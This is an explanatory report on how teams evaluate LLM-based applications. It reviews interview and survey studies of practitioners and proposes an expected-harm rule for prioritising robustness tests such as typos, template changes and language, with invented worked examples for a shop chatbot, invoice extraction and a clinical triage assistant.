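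*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 19 people between February and May 2025. They worked on products as different as clinical documentation and voice control for cars, in organisations of anywhere from a handful of staff to more than 500. Most built on a provider's existing model instead of training their own.

Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 13 tried automated tests. Twelve described "vibe checks", in which they tried some inputs and judged the outputs by feel. Fourteen turned such impressions into explicit criteria, and 14 chose measures mainly for practical reasons. Eleven tried to build reusable tests, though most hadn't got as far as they wanted. The other activities were organisational: 13 agreed on what to measure, 10 argued for time and money to test, and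 6 wrote down what the team had learned.

None of the participants ran a full benchmark suite on their product, and only three used an LLM judge. A data scientist working on tools for law enforcement came closest to a perturbation test, trying different prompts, models and temperature settings and collecting the answers in a spreadsheet for users to rate. The aim was to find good settings, not to check whether changes that shouldn't matter affected the answers.

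For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners in Korean and heard similar accounts. The practitioners' products included banking chatbots and a tool that summarises call centre conversations. In one team, three developers spent an hour or two entering about 100 queries, and if the results looked good, they finalised the template's standing instructions. If a fault affects 1% of messages, a test of 100 typical messages has a 37% chance of not triggering it. Another participant could get people to review outputs only about once a month.

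Larger companies also rely heavily on manual checks. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They received 332 responses, of which 182 covered language models. In that group, 76.6% reported manual testing effort. (Van der Maden and colleagues misquote this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.)

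### Different answers to the same input

When practitioners complain about inconsistency, they often mean that the same input produces different outputs. One of the 19 participants, who worked on a training chatbot, described outputs that worked "two times in five". In the Microsoft survey, 65.6% of respondents reported that evaluations using language models were unreliable, so they often needed several attempts to tell a real fault from chance.

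This makes small tests of wording almost useless. Suppose a prompt succeeds 40% of the time, and a team runs it in two batches of five without changing anything. The batches will differ by at least two successes a third of the time. A team that had fixed a typo between the batches could easily attribute the difference to the fix.

The number of possible inputs adds to the difficulty. Van der Maden and colleagues give the example of company chatbots that must stay consistent across hundreds of thousands of unpredictable queries. In the Microsoft survey, 52.0% of respondents reported that complex prompts involve too many variables to confidently test every aspect and every kind of user input.

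### Why a bad result doesn't point to its cause

Van der Maden and colleagues group the difficulties that their participants described into five challenges.

| Challenge | Participants who described it |
|---|---|
| Turning test results into improvements | 17 |
| Deciding what to measure and what counts as good | 13 |
| Choosing a way to test | 13 |
| Agreeing on what the tests are for | 10 |
| Technical and practical obstacles, such as varying outputs and scarce experts | 10 |

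The most commonly reported problem is called the results-actionability gap, where a team finds that its product does badly but can't tell what to change. For example, if a shop's chatbot tells a customer that the return period is 14 days instead of 30, the search may have retrieved an old policy page, the template may be ambiguous, or the model may have misread a correct page, and the customer sees the same wrong answer in each case.

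Real applications have more parts than that. One data scientist described a failure that might come from a combination of six components, and finding the cause would require a separate set of tests. Another asked, "Which dials do I change?" User feedback can also be hard to act on. A young Black woman who tried the training chatbot found it patronising, which the developers hadn't noticed. They accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the chatbot's persona.

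Some teams then do nothing. At a company that makes case management software, a researcher asked what the team would do if the chatbot's "groundedness" score, which measures how far the retrieved documents support its answers, were only 0.5. The researcher got no clear reply. Other teams start from scratch because that seems easier than finding the fault.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. This works if the causes act separately, but it can miss failures that appear only when causes combine. In a perturbation test, the tester also chooses the change, so a drop in performance well beyond the repeat-run baseline has a known trigger, although the team may still have to find out which component reacted badly to the change.

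### When the model changes but the prompt doesn't

An application's answers can also change because the model's provider releases a new model. Robustness tests change the input and keep the model fixed, so to test an update, the team has to give the old and new models the same input and compare their answers.

In the Microsoft survey, 40.4% of respondents reported problems with moving to a new model. Nahar and colleagues count complaints that minor adjustments can cause large changes as part of this challenge, so the figure may also reflect trouble with prompt edits. One interviewee said that after a new model or any change to the prompt, the team had to "go through everything again". Another said this involved rerunning the tests, having specialists try to provoke harmful output, getting approval from an internal safety board, and comparing the old and new versions on real users.

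Switching to a better model can make a particular application worse, because developers adjust a prompt template to the model they have. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. In this invented example, the shop measures the accuracy of two models with two layouts of its template.

| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 92% | 86% |
| New model | 88% | 95% |

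The shop chose layout A because it worked best with the old model. If it switches models and keeps that layout, it loses four points, whereas switching to layout B as well would gain three. A benchmark that tests each layout on one model at a time would reveal the problem only if the shop looked at both rows together.

Edits to the prompt can also break cases that used to work. Lee and Kahng's participants described a cycle in which a user finds an unexpected failure, the developer adds a rule to the prompt, and someone quickly checks whether the rule helps. One participant spent two months adjusting prompts before settling for the accuracy they had reached. A new rule may fix one customer's case and break another's, and someone who glances at a few outputs can easily miss the new failure.

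Only 29.6% of the Microsoft respondents had tried running automated tests on a schedule, and 36.7% had compared versions on separate groups of users. One interviewee complained that engineers expect every test to pass, as in ordinary software, whereas 63 failures on a benchmark may just show the limits of the system. But if an updated system also fails 63 cases, its behavior may still have changed, because some of those may be cases that the old version handled correctly.

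### Wording, unexpected requests and unreadable output

Developers complained about wording in the early years of these applications. For *Themes of Building LLM-based Applications for Production* (2024), Mailach, Simon and colleagues collected 189 YouTube videos from 2022 to 2024, more than 92 hours in all, in which practitioners discussed their work. They left out tutorials and introductions to tools, which removed the most obvious sales material from companies that make testing software, though some speakers may still have had a product to promote.

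An algorithm sorted the transcripts by topic, and the researchers checked and merged the results. Retrieval systems came up in 72 videos and prompt engineering in 41. Speakers described sensitivity to phrasing as a key drawback of prompting, since a slight change in wording could produce a very different output. They mostly meant the developer's own wording. For example, adding "take a deep breath" to an instruction sometimes seemed to improve the answer, though nobody knew why.

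Mailach and colleagues don't report how many speakers mentioned this sensitivity. The count of 41 videos measures how often people discussed prompting, not how often it failed. In the 2025 interviews, prompt wording appears mainly as one of many settings that might explain a bad result.

In more recent studies, participants talk more about what users ask than about how users phrase it. Van der Maden and colleagues report that teams struggled to imagine users' questions, and that some tested only the "happy path", where everything goes as planned. Lee and Kahng's participants found that users of customer-facing systems will "try anything", out of curiosity or to see where the limits are. These participants therefore included irrelevant and abusive messages in their test sets, as well as ordinary questions of varying difficulty.

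An unexpected request often has no agreed right answer until someone sets a policy. Lee and Kahng give the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. Whether this is a banking question or a careers question depends on what the bank wants its chatbot to do, however the customer words it.

A simulation in the same study suggests that routine test messages rarely expose gaps of this kind. The researchers set up two content moderation tasks and four artificial sets of rules, then had a model write test messages. Of the messages written to be typical, 3.1% led to a wrong decision, compared with 63.5% of those the researchers' system wrote to probe unclear points in the prompt. The direction of this difference is more certain than its size, because the researchers were testing their own tool and used another model, with 89% accuracy, to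 sort the messages into categories.

Developers may also have little idea how their users write. Microsoft's privacy rules prevent many teams from reading customers' conversations, so they look at indirect signals, such as ratings and how often the model apologises. In the survey, 42.1% reported relying heavily on synthetic data to create test cases, and this data often came from language models. Models imitating users write tidier messages than people do, so teams that test with this data may never see the typos and fragments that users send.

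Developers check for malformed output. In the Microsoft survey, 44.2% had adopted extensive guardrails, which are automatic checks on a model's input or output. Some guardrails test whether the output has the required format, while others look for harmful content, so the share that checks the format is probably lower. Output verification was the least common of the eight themes in the videos, appearing in 11. Neither study reports how often output was unreadable. Perhaps developers discuss malformed output less because software detects it immediately and a programmer can add a check, whereas a wrong answer in the right format may go unnoticed.

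### Do users struggle more with missing information or with wording?

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks at the problem from the users' side. The Stanford University researchers analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran its analysis software on the conversations and gave the researchers only totals and summaries for groups of conversations. Anthropic believes its pilot with Stanford and two other groups was the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

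A language model labelled each conversation for friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress towards a goal. It found friction in 49.7% of conversations and assigned a source to each case.

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| The user left something out and the model misunderstood | 42.0% |
| The model couldn't do what the user wanted | 28.5% |
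| The user left something out | 18.8% |
| The model made something up | 8.3% |
| The user had adversarial intentions | 0.6% |

Missing information therefore played a part in 60.8% of conversations with friction, or about 30% of all conversations. The published breakdown has no separate category for typos or awkward wording, so it can't be used to compare them directly with missing information. If a typo made the model misunderstand a request, the labelling model may have counted it under one of the other sources.

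How users tried to recover is some indirect evidence. In 49.7% of conversations with friction, users repaired the misunderstanding, for example by supplying missing material or correcting the model. In 22.3%, they reformulated the request, for example by rewording it or sending a screenshot instead of a link. Repairs were productive in 61.8% of cases. Shao and colleagues report that reformulating was less successful, and that changing only the language was unproductive in 19.8% of cases.

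If wording were the usual cause of the trouble, rewording should usually fix it. The remaining 80.2% of these attempts had productive or mixed outcomes, but Shao and colleagues don't say how many were fully productive, so it's unclear whether rewording usually works. People may also reword a request mainly when they can't tell what is wrong, which would make rewording look less effective than it is.

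The labels are another weak point. While developing them, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations for each characteristic. The labels agreed only 56% of the time at first, so the researchers revised the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on all ten. They then used 10,000 conversations to check that the labels varied enough to be useful, but didn't check that they were correct. Because the instructions were revised to fit those ten conversations, agreement on them is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on a quarter of a million others.

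Missing information probably troubles Claude.ai's users more often than wording does, because it accounts for such a large share of the visible problems. The difference may be smaller in an application built for one purpose. The shop's chat can look up the order, and its template already contains the returns policy, so a customer has less to explain. Friction, like complaints, covers only problems that show up in the conversation. A patient who gets worse advice because they wrote in lower case may not notice.

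### What developers report and what researchers test

Published tests often focus on damaged words, which make up a large share of both Tran's catalogue and Brittlebench. ServiceNow, which tested models for its own kind of work, also covered reordered prompts, other languages and output formats. The table compares the concerns that practitioners and users report with the tests described so far.

| Reported concern | What researchers test |
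|---|---|
| Different answers to the same input | Repeat runs, but only in some studies |
| A new model that upsets a working prompt | Mostly changed prompts with the model held fixed |
| Requests that nobody foresaw | Very little, since the right answer may depend on a policy |
| Missing information | Mostly outside robustness tests, though some agent tests remove information |
| Instructions that are sensitive to small edits | Many paraphrases and layouts |
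| Output that software can't read | Schemas and several output formats |

The clearest mismatch in the other direction is typos, which researchers test in almost every benchmark. They are not among the five challenges in van der Maden and colleagues' study or the nine in the Microsoft study. Typos may rarely cause serious trouble, which would fit the small average losses of strong models. Or developers may not notice the trouble, which would fit the medical tests in which individual advice changed while average accuracy stayed the same. The interviews don't establish which explanation is right, so they don't show that researchers are wasting their time on typos.

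In the Microsoft survey, fewer companies reported that they had adopted robustness evaluation (33.5%) than security evaluation (59.8%) or safety evaluation (55.9%). The paper doesn't define "robustness", so some of the 33.5% may have tested resistance to attacks rather than to ordinary variation.

There is hardly any practitioner evidence on agents to compare with the tests. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a paper on software engineering agents, existing interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues took some of the changes in their agent benchmark from problems that developers had reported. That suggests those changes are realistic, but it doesn't show how common each one is.

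### Can samples of this size support a ranking?

Nineteen interviews can reveal a problem that researchers had overlooked, but they can't rank problems by how common they are. If the 19 participants had been a random sample of developers, the true share of developers with a problem would probably lie within the range shown in the table (a 95% confidence interval).

| Participants who described the problem | Probable share of all developers |
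|---|---|
| 10 of 19 | 32% to 73% |
| 13 of 19 | 46% to 85% |
| 17 of 19 | 69% to 97% |

The ranges overlap too much to establish an order, and they would overlap even more with five participants. Even if all five of Lee and Kahng's interviewees had named the same problem, the true share could be as low as 48%.

The participants weren't a random sample either. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted people who already cared about testing. The interviews were also fairly open, so a developer who didn't mention typos may have had no trouble with them, forgotten them, or thought them too minor to bring up.

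The Microsoft survey can support somewhat finer distinctions. If the 182 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven points, so the gap between robustness evaluation (33.5%) and safety evaluation (55.9%) would be too large to be chance, though the gap between safety and security could be. However, fewer than 3% of the people who received the survey responded, all the respondents worked for one company, and those who care most about testing may have been the most likely to respond.

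A survey asking developers which kind of input change causes them the most trouble would need about 385 randomly chosen respondents to estimate the share giving each answer to within five percentage points. It would also miss any failures the developers hadn't noticed.

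## How should a team decide what to test first?

No team can test every possible change to the input, and neither the benchmarks nor the interviews provide a ranking that fits every application. But a team can work out its own order with a simple rule:

expected harm = share of requests affected × rate of extra wrong answers × cost of a wrong answer

The rate of extra wrong answers is the share of affected requests whose answer goes from right to wrong because of the change. To calculate it, the team subtracts the repeat-run baseline, which is the share of answers that go from right to wrong between two identical runs. If 5% of answers go from right to wrong when the message contains typos, and the baseline is 2%, the rate is 3%.

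The table applies the first two parts of the rule to 10,000 requests to the online shop's chat. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Requests affected | Right-to-wrong flips beyond the baseline | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in the message | 3,000 | 3% | 90 |
| Reordered template | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Message in Spanish | 500 | 12% | 60 |

If every wrong answer is equally harmful, the template is the first thing to test and Spanish is the last, even though the template has the lowest flip rate and Spanish has the highest.

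Different costs can reverse that order. Suppose a wrong answer after a template change costs the shop €2 on average, because most mistakes are minor, and one after a typo costs €5. A wrong answer to a Spanish message costs €10, because the shop has no Spanish-speaking staff to sort it out. The totals are then €400 for the template, €450 for typos and €600 for Spanish.

The template's 200 errors occur only if a developer reorders the template, and a test before release can prevent them all. Typos and Spanish messages arrive every day whatever the team does. So it makes sense to test each template edit when someone proposes it, and to use the rule mainly to divide the remaining testing effort.

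The rule does not count wrong answers that a change corrects. That is reasonable for finding harm, but not for deciding whether to release a new template. A template that makes 200 right answers wrong and corrects 300 wrong ones raises accuracy by one point, but the team should still read the 200 new errors in case they are worse than the 300 it corrected.

How serious a mistake would be is usually the hardest part to estimate. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says mistakes are more serious if they can damage someone's health or opportunities, if they affect vulnerable people, or if other systems act on the output. A rough scale of 1, 10 and 100 is often good enough, because the order of testing depends only on how serious the mistakes are relative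 to each other.

### The test, step by step

1. Take a random sample of real requests from the log and write down the right answer to each. Add some rare requests where a mistake would be expensive, but count them separately so that the sample still reflects normal traffic.
2. Choose changes that appear in the log or that developers plan to make, and count how often each occurs. Edit only the text that would really change. Bogavelli and colleagues, for example, put spelling mistakes only in text that a user could write, and changed the order of instructions only in the template.
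3. Check that the original answer is still right after each edit. If there are too many edits to read, start with those that caused a flip, because faulty edits are likely to be among them.
4. Run the unchanged prompt several times to get the repeat-run baseline.
5. Test one change at a time, then pairs that often occur together, such as Spanish and typos.
6. Read the answers that flipped. This can reveal what went wrong, and whether the fault lies in the application or the scoring. IMDA warns that a very low score sometimes comes from a faulty LLM judge.
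7. Repeat the test after every change of model or prompt, since either can break requests that used to work.

When a program applies two changes, the team should also record their order, since the order can affect the resulting text. If a language model rewrites the inputs, the team should save the rewritten texts. Otherwise, the next test may use different wording as well as a different model.

To test the effect of typos, a team can also take misspelt messages from the log, correct them by hand and compare the answers to the two versions. That way, the team doesn't have to invent realistic mistakes.

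If the team edits the template to fix the flips it has found, it needs new requests to check the fix. Otherwise, the template may work only on the requests it was adjusted for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in adjusting prompts. The network suggests using a handful of items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompt, and 20% to 30% for the final measurement. With 500 requests, that leaves only 100 to 150 for the final measurement, which may be too few.

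### How many requests are enough?

Suppose an application always gives the same answer to an identical prompt, and typos change 15 of 500 answers from right to wrong. The measured rate is 3%, but another sample of 500 would probably give a slightly different rate. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for several sample sizes, calculated with Wilson's formula, a standard method for percentages.

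| Requests tested | Right-to-wrong flips | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 200 | 6 | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 500 | 15 | 1.8% to 4.9% |
| 2,000 | 60 | 2.3% to 3.8% |

Testing four times as many requests roughly halves the width of the interval.

Even testing 500 requests for each change would not settle the order in the shop's example. Per 10,000 requests, the range would be 55 to 147 extra errors for typos, 109 to 364 for the reordered template and 47 to 76 for Spanish. The template clearly causes more errors than Spanish, but typos could rank above or below either. The team could test more requests, but if two changes are this close, it may not matter much which one it tackles first.

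IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers may be enough to cover a topic, but they are small for measuring flips. If the true flip rate is 3%, a test of 50 requests has a 22% chance of finding none. With 200 requests, that chance falls to 0.2%, but the estimate is still imprecise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a power analysis where possible, which means calculating in advance how many items a test needs to detect an effect of a given size.

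Running the same requests more often doesn't replace testing more requests. If a team runs 500 requests five times, it gets 2,500 answers, but the five answers to one request tend to be right or wrong together. In a report on the statistics of benchmark scores, NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can account for this grouping, and finds that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. A simpler option is to average the runs for each request and treat each average as one data point.

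### Compare both versions of the same request

The team should run every request in both its original and its changed form, which is called a paired comparison. If it tested typos on one group of requests and clean text on another, a difference in results might come from one group having harder questions.

This invented result shows how much pairing helps:

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos |
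|---|---|---|
| Right without typos | 435 | 15 |
| Wrong without typos | 5 | 45 |

Accuracy falls from 90% (450 of 500) to 88% (440 of 500). The 480 requests with the same result in both versions don't contribute to the drop, so only the other 20 matter. If b is the number of right-to-wrong flips, c the number of wrong-to-right flips and n the number of requests, the standard error of the accuracy drop is:

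√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error of the accuracy drop is √(20 − 100/500) / 500, or about 0.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so typos probably do some harm. If the same two accuracies had come from separate groups of 500 requests, the interval would run from −1.9 to 5.9 points, and the team couldn't tell whether typos did any harm. It would need about 2,500 requests in each group to match the paired test's precision.

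Most applications also vary between identical runs, so the team needs at least two runs of the original prompt and one of the changed prompt. Among the requests that the first run got right, the team counts the errors in each of the other two runs. If the second original run gets 5 wrong and the run with typos gets 20 wrong, the typos account for 15 extra errors in 500 requests. The rate is still 3%, but the interval is now wider, at roughly 1.1% to 4.9% if the two runs fail on different requests.

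### How official guidance compares

IMDA's guidance comes closest to this procedure among the guidance discussed here. It covers finished applications and draws on a pilot with more than 30 companies. The International Network wrote its document for outside evaluators, mainly to help them measure what models can do.

| Part of the test | IMDA | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of requests | Close to what the application will receive, with synthetic data as an option | As close to real use as practical |
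| Changes to the input | Rewording, spelling errors, unusual requests and adversarial phrasing | Prompt adjustments that bring out a model's abilities |
| Repeat runs | The full set or a subset | Several runs per item |
| Reading the results | Failures sorted by category | Records of failed and unexpected runs |
| Later tests | After changes to the model, prompt or features, and at regular reviews | Detailed records of versions and settings, so that others can repeat the test |

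The two purposes explain the difference in the second row. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do can reasonably rewrite the prompt until it works well. A shop needs to know how its chat handles the messages customers send, so it should test the template it actually uses.

IMDA includes both spelling errors and adversarial phrasing in its definition of robustness. A team should report the two separately, because doing well on one doesn't reliably predict doing well on the other. The team should also be careful when following IMDA's suggestion to use synthetic data, because model-written messages tend to be tidier than real ones.

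When a team can't repeat the whole test, IMDA suggests repeating a smaller set, such as prompts that produced borderline unsafe answers. That may be a good way to look for dangerous failures, but the repeat-run baseline needs a random subset. Borderline answers probably change more often than others, so subtracting their flip rate from that of the whole sample could hide a real effect.

IMDA also advises teams to set a passing mark before they test, so that nobody lowers it to fit the result. For example, the shop could reject a new template if it breaks more than 1% of answers. IMDA allows teams to adjust the mark afterwards if they have evidence and record their reasons. It warns that an application with 99% accuracy can still be unacceptable if the remaining 1% of answers are dangerous.

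NIST, the US standards institute, has published two relevant drafts. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first, which covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. The International Network's document builds on that draft. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced the second, a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment around an organisation's own goals. A custom assessment suits applications better than a standard benchmark does, because the consequences of a wrong answer vary so much between applications. The comment period for the second draft ended on 6 October 2026.

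NIST has also evaluated complete applications. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot of its ARIA programme, according to a 2025 NIST report.

GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the ARIA programme evaluates how systems perform in varied real-world conditions and combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers.

### A support chatbot

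The shop's chat answers customers directly, so nobody catches a mistake before it reaches them. The team should score the decision and any dates or amounts, and ignore harmless differences in wording. It should count wrongly refused refunds, which harm the customer, separately from wrongly granted ones, which cost the shop money.

With the invented flip rates above and equal costs, the team should test a proposed template change first, then typos, then Spanish messages. Spanish messages would have to rise from 5% to about 17% of traffic to cause as many errors as the reordered template. A shop expanding into Spain should therefore recalculate the order before it launches there.

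The closest published test is Bogavelli and colleagues' task of answering questions from reference documents. The shop can use their robustness scores to help choose which changes to try, but not as flip rates, because the scores also fall when an answer improves.

### A data-extraction service

Suppose a company uses a model to copy the supplier, date and total from invoices into its accounts. The likely changes to the input are scanning errors, new invoice layouts and edits to the template or output format. How customers type hardly matters. The table shows invented figures for 10,000 invoices.

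| Problem | Invoices affected | Extra failures | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A template edit makes some output unreadable | 10,000 | 2%, or 200 | €0.10 for another model call | €20 |
| Scanning errors in the labels make the model copy the wrong amount | 1,500 | 1%, or 15 | €40 to correct a payment | €600 |

The unreadable output is more than ten times as common, but the wrong amounts cost 30 times as much in total. This assumes that software detects the unreadable output and a second attempt works. If the whole system stops instead, the template edit could easily become the more expensive problem.

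The team should alter the labels around the total and leave the digits alone, since a changed amount would change the right answer.

Scoring an invoice service is easier than scoring a chatbot, because a program can compare most fields with the correct values. In their form-filling task, Bogavelli and colleagues require an exact match for field names and for values from a fixed list, but accept free text that shares enough words with the correct value. Scoring for invoices should also require exact matches for dates and amounts, after converting them to a common format. With automatic scoring, the team can test thousands of invoices if it already has the correct values.

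### A patient-message assistant

A clinic might use a model to summarise patients' histories and suggest how urgently each person needs care. IMDA gives a similar example and warns that such a chatbot could leave out important information, misjudge symptoms or systematically recommend less care for some groups. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), which matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 testing firms, notes that clinical applications have less tolerance for error than customer service chatbots.

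The direction of a flip matters more for the clinic than for the shop. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 messages are entirely in lower case, and this changes 1% of their answers to recommend too little care and another 1% to recommend too much, affecting 40 patients each way. If the clinic considers a missed referral 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, missed referrals account for 98% of the expected harm. The clinic should test lower case and extra spaces early, since both pushed advice towards less care in Gourabathina and colleagues' study. It should also compare results across groups of patients.

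Ranking tests by expected harm may put emergencies too low on the list because they are rare, even though a single mistake could kill someone. For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends "hard gates", which are limits an application must meet whatever its average score. The clinic could collect messages that describe emergencies, have clinicians check the altered versions, and block a release if the application advises any of these patients to stay at home in any run.

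Passing such a test doesn't prove the assistant is safe. If 0.6% of emergency messages led to the wrong advice, a test of 500 such messages would still find no failures about one time in 20. The clinic therefore still needs clinicians to check the advice and must give them enough time to do it. IMDA warns that people who review a large volume of a system's output can become tired or trust it too readily.
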